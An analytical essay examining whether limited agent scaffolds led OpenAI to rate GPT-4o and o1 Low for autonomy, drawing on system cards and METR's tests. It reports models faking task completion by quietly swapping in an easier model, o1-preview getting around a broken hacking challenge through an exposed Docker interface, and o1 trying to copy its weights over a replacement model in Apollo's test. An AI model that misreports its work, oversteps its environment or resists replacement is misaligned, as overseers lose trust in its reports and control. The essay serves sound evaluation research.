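# Did weak agent scaffolds cause OpenAI's Low autonomy ratings for GPT-4o and o1?

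## What the Low ratings meant and what a scaffold does

In 2024 OpenAI published safety assessments of its language models GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1. One of the risks it assessed was model autonomy, roughly a model's capacity to carry out long chains of actions without a person directing each one. A model would need this capacity in order to copy its own weights out of its developer's control (self-exfiltration), improve itself, or obtain money and computing power. OpenAI rated all three models Low for autonomy, the lowest of four ratings.

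Much of the evidence came from tests in which a small program connected the model to a computer, ran the commands the model wrote and fed the results back to it. Engineers call this program a scaffold, or a harness. OpenAI's scaffolds were fairly simple, and the same model can do far better in one scaffold than in another. The Low ratings might therefore reflect the scaffolds as much as the models' abilities.

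### The three ratings

OpenAI published the first rating in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August. (A system card is a developer's safety report on a model.) It rated GPT-4o Low for autonomy, cybersecurity and biological threats, and Medium for persuasion, where the model's written arguments only just reached the Medium threshold. In the *o1 system card*, dated 12 September, OpenAI rated o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It gave o1-preview Low for autonomy and cybersecurity, and Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI (2024) repeated those ratings for the full o1 in a second card on 5 December. All three models were Medium overall, because OpenAI took a model's overall rating from its worst category.

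The overall rating therefore gives no information about autonomy for any of the three models. A Medium rating for autonomy would also have had limited practical effect. OpenAI's rules let it deploy any model that rated Medium or below after safety measures, so the rating would not have blocked a release or changed the overall rating. It might still have redirected some effort, since OpenAI strengthened its safeguards when persuasion and the weapons category rose to Medium, with a focus on those two areas. The binding constraints began at the next level, High, where the company had promised to harden its security and hold back deployment until safeguards reduced the risk.

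### How OpenAI defined the levels

The rules for these ratings come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a policy on catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI graded risk in four categories as Low, Medium, High or Critical.

A model rated Low on autonomy "can take discrete actions if explicitly instructed to do so". OpenAI meant single steps taken while helping a person, where anyone can see the step and its result.

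A model can qualify for Medium in two ways. The first is that it "can robustly complete a diverse set of chained actions and acquire resources", such as starting a rented server on Amazon's cloud and completing a paid job on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. The second is that, "with basic scaffolding", it can use off-the-shelf software to carry out "well-specified coding tasks" in a code repository that is standalone, a toy, or handcrafted. OpenAI did not say how long such tasks should take a skilled person.

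High is a large step up because the model must handle open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a production codebase, and those tasks must be a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI's example is a code change that trains a new model on highly diverse data to make it better at editing code. Critical covers models that can survive and replicate profitably in the wild with minimal instruction, steal their own weights despite current security, or do AI research with no human help.

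These definitions leave a gap. A model that strings several actions together but often loses its way does more than Low describes but less than the first route to Medium requires, because that route's definition includes the word "robustly". In practice, OpenAI treated Low as everything short of Medium. It said it rated GPT-4o Low because the model did not advance self-exfiltration, self-improvement or resource acquisition enough to meet the Medium threshold, and it gave nearly the same reason for o1. The threshold for the second route is less clear. Read literally, it sounds undemanding, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a post about a benchmark of real software bugs, calls autonomous software engineering a key component of Medium autonomy.

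By OpenAI's own standard, a gain from a better scaffold was a legitimate reason to raise a rating. The second route to Medium mentions only basic scaffolding, which might suggest that a feat needing an elaborate scaffold would not count. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI committed itself to testing the "worst known case", with tailored prompts and versions of the model fine-tuned for the misuse in question, and to setting risk levels with the best known elicitation techniques. (Elicitation is effort spent on bringing out what a model can do, through prompts, scaffolds, tools, repeated tries or further training.) The framework's mock scorecard also supports this more demanding reading, because its imagined evidence for a Medium autonomy rating includes a model that can buy server space "with extensive scaffolding".

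Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was dropping the distinction between Low and Medium, a few months after o3-mini had become its first model to reach Medium for autonomy. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to a list of research topics that did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking.

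### Who decided, and on what

OpenAI's Preparedness team ran the tests. For some of them, called "indicators", the team had mapped results to possible risk levels in advance. The results then went to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members came from across the company. When a model met an indicator threshold, or looked close to meeting one, the group analysed the data further before settling on a level. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership (by default the chief executive) made the final decision, and the board of directors could reverse it.

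No score automatically determined a rating. The December card gives no numerical cut-off for autonomy, so an outsider cannot tell from it how many more tasks o1 would have had to solve to be rated Medium. The group assessed each o1 model before and after the safety training applied for release (the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions) and gave both versions the same rating. OpenAI described this as erring on the side of caution.

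OpenAI also wrote that readers should treat the o1 results as a lower bound, and that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding "could elicit behaviors beyond what we observed". Eight weeks later, in the o3-mini card, OpenAI (2025) used almost the same sentence but changed "could" to "are likely to".

### What a scaffold does

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a server on its own. A scaffold is the software that lets it do these things, and the simplest kind is a loop.

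In an invented example, the task is to start a web server that returns the current time. The program sends the model the task and a note saying it can write terminal commands in a certain format. The model replies with a command that lists the files in the current folder. The program finds the command in the reply, runs it, adds the output to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back to the model. The model then writes a short server script and a command to run it. The command fails because another process is already using the port. The program adds the error message to the transcript, and on the next round the model picks a different port. The server starts, the model writes that it has finished, and the program stops the loop. A grading script then requests the page and checks whether it returns the current time.

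OpenAI's scaffold for o1 in the terminal followed this pattern. OpenAI described it as a simple tool harness that finds the Python calls in the model's answer and runs them.

Developers can change almost every part of the loop, including the tools and the command format. A model with a proper file editor or a web browser needs fewer workarounds than one with a bare terminal. If the expected command format differs from what the model learned in training, the program may fail to recognise a sensible command, and the run then fails for a reason that has little to do with the model's ability.

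How a scaffold handles context matters because the model has only the transcript to work from. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can take in at once, and long runs fill it. In hacking tests, OpenAI saw GPT-4o fill its window by printing large files. A scaffold that shortened long outputs or summarised older parts of the transcript would have prevented that failure.

A scaffold can also ask for several candidate actions at each step and have the model, or a second model, choose the best. This uses more text per step, which testers usually limit with a token budget, the amount a model may read and write in one attempt. Some testers cap the rounds of tool use instead. OpenAI allowed GPT-4o 30 rounds per attempt on the hacking tests and later allowed o1 60. Testers can also give the model more attempts at the same task, or fine-tune it on examples of good agent behaviour.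 Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it is not strictly scaffolding, but it is a form of elicitation, and OpenAI's framework called for it.

The combined effect of such choices can be large. OpenAI noted that GPT-4, an older model, fixed 2.7% of the software bugs in one test set with an early scaffold that looked up relevant text for it, and 28.3% with a later scaffold called CodeR.

### Counting attempts

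Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. The usual notation is pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has four tasks, and a model's chances on a single try are 50%, 10%, 1% and zero.

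| Task | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |
| B | 10% | 65% | 100% |
| C | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 15% | 44% | 66% |

The same model scores 15% or 66% depending on how many tries you count. Most of the increase comes from tasks the model could already do sometimes, and no number of tries helps with task D.

Whether pass@1 or a many-attempt figure such as pass@100 is more relevant to risk depends on whether anyone can tell a good attempt from a bad one. For coding questions from its job interviews, OpenAI reported pass@128 because the questions came with tests, so one could run all 128 answers and submit one that passed. For real software bugs it preferred pass@1, because an engineer fixing a bug doesn't see the final tests beforehand. Autonomy tasks also vary. A model configuring a server can see whether the server responds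 and easily try again, but a model trying to copy its weights past a security team may not get a second attempt. The first route to Medium also requires robust performance, which a high pass@100 with a low pass@1 does not show.

### Gain and distance

Better elicitation would have changed the rating from Low to Medium only if it raised the measured score enough to reach the score needed for Medium.

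Suppose the threshold is 50%. A model that scores 20% and gains 15 points from a better scaffold has nearly doubled its score but is still rated Low, while a model that scores 45% needs only 5 more points to reach the threshold. In the first case, the testers underestimated the model but rated it correctly. Even strong evidence that better scaffolds raise scores therefore can't show that weak scaffolds caused the Low ratings without an estimate of how far the models were from the threshold. Calling the results a lower bound isn't enough either, because it doesn't show how much higher the scores could have been.

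Both the distance and the gain are hard to measure. T was a judgement by the Safety Advisory Group about a written definition, applied to several tests at once, so the distance depends partly on how one reads the definition. The gain has no known upper limit. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, pointed out in its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) that there is no way to prove an elicitation technique can't be improved further. One can still look at the gains that people actually got from these models, or from similar ones, on similar tasks.

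The size of those gains depends on the original scaffold and the task. GPT-4's tenfold improvement started from a primitive scaffold, and a model that already has a decent one has less left to gain. If a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, with no chance to recover, it finishes about 11% of its runs. At 95% per step, which might only require fixing the command format and trimming long outputs, it finishes about 60%. Modest repairs to a scaffold can therefore produce very large gains on long tasks. But if the model cannot do one of the ten steps at all, the same repairs to the other nine leave its score at zero.

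## What OpenAI tested and how

OpenAI tested autonomy in four ways: questions from its own job interviews, repairs to real software, tasks a model would have to complete to replicate itself, and machine-learning engineering. These tests depend on the scaffold to very different degrees. An interview question needs almost no scaffold because the model only has to write an answer, but a task that takes dozens of commands can fail if the scaffold misreads one of them.

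### Interview questions

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o solved 95% of coding questions from the company's research engineer interviews at least once in 100 attempts. It scored 61% on multiple-choice questions, where OpenAI counted the model's most common answer across 32 attempts as final.

OpenAI tested the o1 models on 18 coding problems and 97 multiple-choice questions. It reported that o1-preview scored 76.8% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4o. In December, OpenAI reported that o1 scored 18 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on multiple choice, and 10 points higher on the coding problems with one attempt per problem.

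Better scaffolds could have raised GPT-4o's coding score only slightly, since it was already close to the maximum. High scores on these questions are also weak evidence for a higher rating. The questions take about an hour, while OpenAI noted that real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year, and it cautioned that success on the questions might not carry over to research.

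### Software repairs

OpenAI tested software engineering with SWE-bench Verified, its checked set of 500 real bugs. The model receives a code repository and a description of the problem, and must write a patch (a change to the code) that passes tests it can't see. The three system cards contain seven scores for GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1, all for a single attempt.

| Model version | Card | Scaffold | Bugs fixed |
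|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August | public, not named | 19% |
| GPT-4o | September | Agentless | 33.2% |
| o1-preview, near-final | September | Agentless | 28.4% |
| o1-preview, before safety training | September | Agentless | 38.4% |
| o1-preview, final | September | Agentless | 41.4% |
| o1-preview, final | December | Agentless | 41.3% |
| o1, near-final | December | Agentless | 40.9% |

GPT-4o's score rose from 19% in the August card to 33.2% in the September one. OpenAI obtained the lower figure on 477 of the 500 bugs, with what it called the best post-training and public scaffolds available at the time. It obtained the higher figure on all 500 with Agentless, an open-source scaffold that leads the model through a fixed sequence of steps. The 23 extra bugs can't explain the rise. GPT-4o fixed 166 bugs in the second run, and even if those included all 23, it would still have fixed 143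 of the other 477, or 30%. The two runs may have used differently trained versions of GPT-4o, so the scaffold may not explain the whole rise, but it is the most likely main cause. OpenAI did not change GPT-4o's rating.

OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files through tools, so it tested the model with Agentless, the open-source scaffold that performed best when OpenAI first set up the test. It kept Agentless for o1 three months later. Each model had five tries at producing a patch for each bug. In the December scoring, OpenAI averaged success over only the tries that produced a patch, and counted the bug as a failure if none did. If two tries produce nothing and one of the other three passes, the model scores one third on that bug instead of one fifth. This method therefore already left out some of the formatting failures that a poor fit between model and scaffold causes.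 OpenAI still thought that better scaffolding, more computation at run time or fine-tuning would probably raise o1's score further.

### Replication and resource tasks

The tests most relevant to the main worry about autonomy covered autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), in which a model obtains resources and runs copies of itself without human help. OpenAI didn't test replication itself, but steps that a highly autonomous model should be able to take before it becomes dangerous, such as getting a language model to run on another machine. A model that can't take these steps can't replicate, though one that can may still be harmless. Failures are therefore reassuring, but only if the model caused them and not the scaffold.

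OpenAI gave GPT-4o two main tasks. The first was to build a proxy for OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to OpenAI's models. The proxy had to authenticate its users, and OpenAI described the job as simple software engineering in service of fraud. For the second task, GPT-4o had access to an account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where it had to load an open-source language model and set it up to answer requests over the web. OpenAI also set simplified versions of the tasks that gave hints or covered only part of the work.

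OpenAI reported a success rate of 0% across 100 trials, although GPT-4o completed some of the steps. A model with a 3% success rate would fail all 100 trials only about 5% of the time, so GPT-4o's true rate in that setup was probably below 3%. Its rate could have been higher in a different setup, and OpenAI's only description of the one it used was that GPT-4o had the relevant tools.

The o1 models had three main tasks. The hardest was to build a web server that takes requests for a language model and authenticates its users through the Bitcoin network. Another was to put Mistral 7B, a small open-source language model, in a Docker container (a self-contained software package) and make it answer requests at a set address on an existing network. The last was to open an account with a cloud provider and start a machine with an A100, a powerful AI chip.

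OpenAI ran the first two tasks in a Linux terminal with its simple harness for Python calls. It had written that harness for o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, and mentioned no new version for o1. For the GPU task, it used a browser harness from Ranger, a software testing company. Ranger's program gives the model a simplified version of the web page's code, with optional screenshots, and the model responds with its next action.

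None of the o1 models completed a main task to OpenAI's satisfaction. They did much better on the subtasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet, starting a Docker container and generating text with GPT-2, a small, old model. The highest subtask success rate in the December results was 99%. Small errors that add up over a long task would produce this pattern.

### Why OpenAI rejected some passes

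A grading program checked each run and occasionally passed the models on the proxy and Mistral tasks. OpenAI's staff then read every passing run and found that the model had left major parts of the work undone without saying so. In several runs, it had used an easier model in place of Mistral 7B. OpenAI had found the same kind of problem with GPT-4o, which once started a web server with the right interface but never connected it to a language model.

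Discarding these passes was reasonable. The tasks matter because a replicating model would need a working copy of a particular model, which a server that only looks right from outside doesn't provide. The model's commands evidently ran, so command parsing didn't cause the failure. A scaffold that made the model check its work against the instructions before stopping might have caught some of the omissions, though a model inclined to take shortcuts could also skimp on the check.

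OpenAI reported checking the passes for false successes, but for the o1 models it published no breakdown of failures by cause. Any runs spoiled by the harness would therefore look the same as failures of ability. METR did sort failures by cause in its own tests of these models.

OpenAI reported that in most runs GPT-4o completed individual steps, such as creating login keys or connecting to a remote machine, but then spent a long time fixing simple mistakes by trial and error. It invented facts or misused programming interfaces. These look mainly like the model's own errors, although longer runs or ready access to documentation might have helped it overcome some of them.

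The released o1-preview also scored lower on some subtasks because it often refused to reimplement the OpenAI API. OpenAI accounted for this by charting the higher of the scores from before and after safety training. That was the right choice for a risk test, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the work.

Some results that OpenAI reported under other categories in the cards also bear on autonomy. In one hacking test, the version of o1-preview without safety training could not reach its target because the target container had failed to start. It scanned the network and found that a misconfiguration had exposed the host machine's Docker control interface. It briefly tried to repair the broken container, then started a new copy with a changed command and read the answer from the logs. OpenAI called this benign and within the normal range of system administration.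 A single run gives no success rate, but this one shows that the model could improvise over several steps inside an ordinary tool loop.

The December card also contains results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo let o1 discover memos saying that it was misaligned and that a new model would replace it. In 2% of cases o1 tried to copy what it took to be its own weights over the new model, while GPT-4o never did. Apollo was testing whether a model would try this when it had access to the files, not whether it could defeat a company's security. Apollo thought o1's skills as an agent were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, but according to OpenAI, Apollo's tests were not designed to measure that directly.

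### Machine-learning engineering

OpenAI tested GPT-4o on selected machine-learning engineering tasks from METR and recorded no successes in ten trials. Ten trials is a small sample, since a model with a 25% chance of success on each would still fail all ten about 6% of the time. OpenAI did not describe the scaffold it used.

For o1, OpenAI used MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. The agent normally had 24 hours per competition, and OpenAI measured how often it would have earned at least a bronze medal. OpenAI said the agent used AIDE, a scaffold built for this kind of work. The September card does not include MLE-bench, so the benchmark was not part of the published evidence for o1-preview's original rating.

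With ten attempts at each competition, o1-preview reached bronze or better in 37% of competitions, the near-final o1 in 24%, and o1 before safety training in 27%. The three models scored about the same with fewer attempts. They beat GPT-4o by at least 6 percentage points whether OpenAI counted one attempt or ten.

These results are far above the zeros on the replication tasks, but the difference doesn't show how much a better scaffold helps, because the tasks differ too. A Kaggle competition comes with clean data and a clear score to improve, while the replication tasks require the model to set up unfamiliar systems and notice on its own when something is missing.

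### What the cards leave out

OpenAI published some limits for most of the o1 tests. It published almost none for the replication tasks, where a long run matters most.

| Test of o1 | Scaffold | Published limits |
|---|---|---|
| Interview questions | none described | up to 128 answers for coding, 32 for multiple choice |
| SWE-bench Verified | Agentless | five tries at a patch |
| API proxy, Mistral 7B | parser for Python calls | none per attempt |
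| Renting a GPU | Ranger's browser harness | none per attempt |
| MLE-bench | AIDE | usually 24 hours |
| Hacking challenges (cybersecurity) | Linux security tools | 60 rounds, 12 attempts |

An outsider therefore can't tell whether o1 stopped after 20 commands or 200 on the Mistral task. OpenAI also didn't give a token budget for the task or explain what the harness did when the transcript outgrew the context window. These details could decide the result. A larger budget could have changed it a lot if most runs hit a limit while the model was still fixing errors, but would have changed little if most ended because the model declared itself finished.

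It is also unclear whether OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o for the autonomy tests. In August OpenAI said it had used custom training "where relevant", and for its biology tests it described a research version of GPT-4o that did not refuse dangerous questions. It described nothing similar in the autonomy section. The natural counterpart would have been a version trained on examples of successful terminal work, since GPT-4o lost so much time to simple mistakes.

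Zach Stein-Perlman, who had earlier criticised OpenAI for withholding its test results, welcomed the GPT-4o card in a short post when it was published. He thought the hacking setup sounded good but that much stronger scaffolding or prompting might be possible. On autonomy, he wrote only that it was unclear whether such improvements were possible. That was a fair reading, because the card gives too little detail about the autonomy scaffold for anyone to judge whether it was weak or strong.

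### The same model in two harnesses

The o1 card also compares harnesses directly, in a part unrelated to the autonomy rating. OpenAI ran several models on computer tasks both in its own custom scaffolds and in Ranger's browser harness. On a task to find and download a file from a public online database, o1 scored 83% without the browser harness and 17% with it. o1-preview scored 100% without it and 0% with it.

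On a task that involved placing an order through a website, the browser harness helped some models. o1-mini scored 0% without it and 100% with it, while o1 scored 0% both ways. Neither harness was better overall, so a tester would have had to try both on every task to find each model's best score.

OpenAI described these figures as success rates over ten runs, but ten runs can't produce 83% or 17%. Those percentages fit five successes out of six and one out of six, so o1's comparison may rest on twelve runs. o1-preview's results on the download task are also odd. Without the browser harness, the released version succeeded every time and the version before safety training never did. OpenAI offered no explanation. Safety training is unlikely to teach a model how to download a file, so a small difference in how the two versions formatted their output seems a more plausible cause.

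This matters most for the GPU task, the only main autonomy task that used Ranger's harness. OpenAI reported no attempt at it with any other scaffold. A different scaffold might have helped. But opening an account and renting a machine resembles the ordering task more than the download, and o1 failed the ordering task in both setups.

Scores on the hacking tests rose in a similar way when OpenAI changed its method. In September, OpenAI reported that the final version of o1-preview solved none of the university-level challenges and 7.3% of the professional ones. In December, it reported 25% and 16% for o1-preview, with the same limits of 12 attempts and 60 rounds. OpenAI attributed the difference to an updated evaluation method, which it did not describe. It said the results differed "slightly", which understates the rise from 0% to 25% on the university-level challenges.

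### The "worst known case" and the lower bound

In the December card, OpenAI repeated its framework's aim of testing the "worst known case" and, in the same passage, called the results a lower bound. These are compatible because someone may later elicit more capability than testers have so far. But a "worst known case" isn't very informative unless the testers tried hard, and the effort OpenAI described in the autonomy section consists mostly of a simple parser, another company's browser harness and two public scaffolds.

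The lower-bound passage was new in December. The August and September cards have no such general warning about their risk tests, though OpenAI wrote in September that better prompts, more computation or fine-tuning would probably improve the SWE-bench scores.

The blogger thezvi objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that a developer needs to know the most a model could do before deciding it is safe, which a lower bound doesn't show. The objection is right about what a safety decision requires, but no tester can rule out a better scaffold. The practical substitute for an upper bound is a test score well below the danger level, and outsiders can't measure that margin without a published cut-off.

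### Which o1 OpenAI tested

A second complaint was that OpenAI tested a different version of o1 from the one customers received. When the card came out, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel pointed out that o1 did worse than o1-preview on many of OpenAI's benchmarks. He suspected that the company had compressed the model or cut its thinking time.

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that OpenAI had run some of the benchmarks on an earlier version of o1, which followed instructions less well. Roon wrote that the released o1 should do better than the version behind the MLE-bench scores and was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way", but was not sure why OpenAI hadn't explained this. Another user asked why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the card. Roon answered that fast progress meant the company had to write more of these cards, and that the risk tests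 were meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, more than to show off its abilities.

thezvi quoted the exchange and was not satisfied with that defence, arguing that if the tests are meant to certify a model before release, a weaker version is a poor choice for testing. thezvi also suspected that OpenAI had under-elicited the model, and wrote that it would not be surprising if o1 belonged at Medium in more categories, though a High rating would be. Two days after receiving thezvi's questions, OpenAI had not given a substantive answer.

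The complaint went too far in places. The card did state, in one easily missed sentence, that the o1 in the risk tests was a "near-final" model. On 19 December OpenAI added a fuller account to the web version. It had run the risk tests and the outside testing on the near-final version, but it had run some other tests, including those for disallowed content, on the version released on 5 December. thezvi had assumed that those tests were not run on the released model either. OpenAI said the later changes were small improvements to the same base model in following formats and instructions, and it judged that the earlier risk results still applied. The card does not cover a further improved o1 released on 17 December.

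thezvi had also contrasted OpenAI's weak autonomy results with a stronger showing in METR's tests, on the assumption that METR had the final o1. METR had an earlier version as well. The improvements in the released model therefore can't account for METR's stronger result.

OpenAI noted that the o1-preview scores in the December card came from the final, deployed version. The card therefore compared a finished o1-preview with an unfinished o1, which probably explains the puzzle that started the argument.

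o1-preview's SWE-bench score rose from 28.4% in the near-final version to 41.4% in the final one, almost as much as GPT-4o gained between its two SWE-bench runs. In the September hacking tests, the share of school-level challenges solved rose from 26.7% to 43.0%. OpenAI published those later scores and said that the SWE-bench gain did not change its classification. It published no equivalent rerun for o1. In December, o1 scored lower than o1-preview on the hacking tests, which OpenAI attributed largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. Poor instruction-following causes failed runs in a harness that searches for commands in a set format. The autonomy scores for o1 probably understate the released model for the same reason.

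How much this affected the rating is less clear. The final o1-preview already had the better instruction-following and still did not complete any of the three main replication tasks in the December tests. A similar improvement might have helped o1 more.

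## METR's outside tests and its analysis of failures

METR ran its own autonomy tests on GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1, sorted the failures by cause, and judged how many a better scaffold or a little extra training might have prevented. It tested GPT-4o after the text version was already public, as OpenAI noted in August, and the other two models before release.

### The agent and the tasks

METR ran GPT-4o in a very simple scaffold, an ordinary loop with one action per round. The model could run a Bash command, run Python code or submit an answer.

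METR's scaffold had two ways to keep the transcript from filling the context window. It shortened long outputs, and shortened them further once the agent had used more than half of its token budget. If the transcript still outgrew the window, the scaffold removed the middle and kept the instructions, the first few actions and the most recent ones. This let the agent keep working, though it might lose a fact it had found halfway through.

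The 77 tasks fell into 30 families and covered software engineering, hacking, machine learning, research and reasoning. People took about six minutes on average to set up a simple web server, two hours to repair small code libraries with failing tests, and almost 16 hours to train a model that identifies monkey species from recordings. METR designed the tasks to be easier than real cybercrime or autonomous replication, so a model that matched people on them wouldn't necessarily be dangerous.

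GPT-4o attempted each task ten times. METR gave less weight to each task in a large family, and equal weight to each of six bands of task length, from 1–4 minutes up to 16–64 hours. Tasks that take a person more than an hour therefore carried half the weight in the overall score.

On this measure, GPT-4o did better than OpenAI's older GPT-4 Turbo, slightly worse than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about as well as people given 30 minutes per task. The comparison with people is rough because at most two had attempted each task and their times varied widely. They were contractors with technical backgrounds but weren't always specialists in the subject, and a specialist might have needed much less than 30 minutes to reach the same score.

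METR also found that when GPT-4o completed a task, it often did so at about a tenth of the human cost. But the agents improved their scores less than people did when given more time or tokens. A larger token budget alone would probably have done little for GPT-4o, at least in this scaffold.

### Real failures, spurious failures and trade-offs

In its guidelines on elicitation, METR sorts failures by what it would take to fix them.

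A spurious failure is unrelated to the model's underlying ability. A bug fix, a small scaffold change or a little training removes it, and the same fix works on nearly every other kind of task. METR's examples include a scaffold that accidentally cuts off the task instructions, a model that refuses on ethical grounds, and a model that submits an answer without checking it, with plenty of budget left.

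METR calls a failure "real" if it has no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea or fails to use information from earlier in the transcript. METR also calls a failure real if a better scaffold might fix it but would take a lot of work to build.

A trade-off is a failure that is easy to fix on the task at hand, but the fix could hurt performance on other tasks. For example, if a model runs out of budget because it checks every step, telling it to check less would help on that task but cause mistakes on others.

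Testers who follow the guidelines first improve their agent on a separate set of practice tasks. In the final test, they deal with every spurious failure by fixing the cause and rerunning the task, correcting the mistake and letting the run continue, or counting the run as a success. They leave real failures uncorrected. The resulting score is meant to represent what someone else could get from the model with moderate effort, without the testers having to do all that work themselves.

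The method depends on sorting the failures correctly. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that testers will overestimate the model if they call too many failures spurious, and underestimate it if they miss some spurious ones. When METR wrote the guidelines, it had not tested whether the categories behave as expected, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

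METR offered a practical check for whether a failure comes from a model's habits. An attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot and correct the mistake, GPT-4 should be able to learn to spot it, and the mistake should recur in the same direction.

METR's list of spurious failures includes attempting only an easier version of a task with plenty of budget left. The o1 models did something very similar in OpenAI's tests when they replaced Mistral 7B with an easier model. Under METR's guidelines, the testers would have corrected the substitution and let the model continue if it had budget left. OpenAI described no such step, so nobody outside the company knows how many of those runs would then have succeeded.

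### Why GPT-4o failed

METR had trained annotators read 152 of GPT-4o's failed runs and pick out the most important mistake in each. It judged 78 of these mistakes spurious (51%), 68 real (45%) and 6 trade-offs (4%). It also sorted them by type.

| Most important mistake | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reasoning about what to do next | 43 | 28% |
| Seriously flawed plan | 25 | 16% |
| Submitting an answer too early | 18 | 12% |
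| Faulty code | 15 | 10% |
| Misreading a result | 12 | 8% |
| Twelve rarer types | 39 | 26% |

The two sets of figures together show that METR used the word "spurious" broadly. Even if every early submission and every rarer mistake was spurious, that accounts for only 57 runs, so at least 21 of the 78 spurious failures involved reasoning, planning, coding or reading results. Many people would call those failures of ability, but METR counted them as spurious because they looked fixable in a general way.

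Some of the transcripts support that judgement. On one of the easiest tasks, GPT-4o had to find the word behind a hash, a string of characters that a program computes from the word. It wrote a script to search for the word, ran it once and then submitted "fence", apparently at random. In a hacking challenge, it wrote a sensible plan for decrypting the answer but submitted an invented one without carrying out the plan. In another run, it filled a command with blank characters until the command broke. A scaffold could catch that failure with ordinary error handling.

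Other transcripts show considerable skill. In one, GPT-4o took apart a compiled program, found the scrambled password inside, worked out how to unscramble it and checked the result before submitting. With the same scaffold, the model could work carefully on one run and give up for no visible reason on the next. This inconsistency leaves room for better elicitation, because a scaffold only has to get the model to do more often what it can already do.

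### Correcting one kind of mistake

METR tried to fix one type of failure, because a fix is stronger evidence than a judgement that a failure looks fixable. It chose a mistake that seemed especially easy to correct, in which the agent suddenly jumped to a conclusion that nothing in its earlier reasoning supported, often just before submitting its answer.

METR took ten failed runs from five tasks and rewound each to the point where the mistake occurred. It then had GPT-4o propose the next action several times, chose the first proposal without the mistake, and let the run continue. If the mistake came back, METR repeated the process. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Of the six that still failed, three repeated nearly the same action until they ran out of tokens.

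People corrected these mistakes, but a scaffold could probably have done so. METR showed GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, 20 examples of the mistake and asked whether the last action followed from the reasoning before it. GPT-4 Turbo identified the problem in all 20. METR didn't report how often it would wrongly flag a sound action, although a false alarm would usually only mean generating another proposal.

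The result gives some support to the view that scaffolds held GPT-4o back, but the experiment was small and used favourable cases. METR chose the runs from tasks where it knew spurious failures were common. It also reported no comparison in which it rewound the same runs and let them continue without filtering the actions, so some of the four might have succeeded on a second try anyway.

METR described its elicitation of GPT-4o as limited and expected more advanced agents to complete more of the tasks. But it knew of no change that could be built in a few hours and would have substantially improved the results. Its evidence for GPT-4o therefore suggests that a moderate gain was possible with some work.

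### o1-preview and the lack of an upper bound

METR had much less time with o1-preview. According to OpenAI, METR received an early version on 26 August 2024 and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and finished testing on 9 September. That gave it two weeks in total, including six days with o1-preview itself. In its guide, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could carry out its elicitation procedure within a month.

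With a basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than existing public models. It struggled to use its tools and respond to their output. Under METR's guidelines, this is a sign of inadequate elicitation, because a new model shouldn't be noticeably worse than earlier ones at basic agent skills. However, o1-preview seemed better than public models at writing code in a single step, making plans and suggesting corrections.

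METR therefore adapted the scaffold to those strengths. In the new version, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini advised other models, and the scaffold chose among several options at each step. The resulting agents performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with the basic scaffold. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so the basic scaffold had suited o1-preview unusually badly.

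METR reported that o1-preview did no better on METR's tasks than the best public model, but it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. The model reasoned and planned well, and a little work on the scaffold had already raised its score substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and METR thought only a small proportion reflected fundamental limits of the model. It expected further gains from more computation at run time or a little fine-tuning. With the adapted scaffold, the agent also made some progress on two of seven difficult AI research tasks.

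The short access period is a problem for this kind of testing in general. Developers use such tests to find out before release whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. If testers need weeks just to learn how to run a new kind of model, they may not get the answer until the model is public.

### A scaffold that chooses among six commands

METR's work on o1-preview led to a scaffold called Triframe. According to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), an advisor in Triframe thinks about strategy, actors propose commands, and raters compare the proposals. The scaffold runs only the highest-rated command.

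*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), many of whose contributors worked at METR, describes the version of the scaffold used for o1. The model first writes one plan. It then writes three commands based on the plan and three that ignore it, so that a bad plan doesn't spoil every option. It scores each command twice, from −2 to 2. The scaffold averages the two scores, runs the best command and adds the result to the transcript, and the cycle repeats.

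In an invented example, the task is to repair a program that fails a test. The advisor suggests finding out why the test fails. The actors propose three actions that follow this advice (run the test, open the test file, or search for the function it uses) and three that ignore it (reinstall a package, rewrite the function at once, or submit the program as it is). The raters give "run the test" scores of 2 and 1, an average of 1.5, and "submit" scores of −2 and −1. The scaffold runs the test, and the model learns from the error message what to repair.

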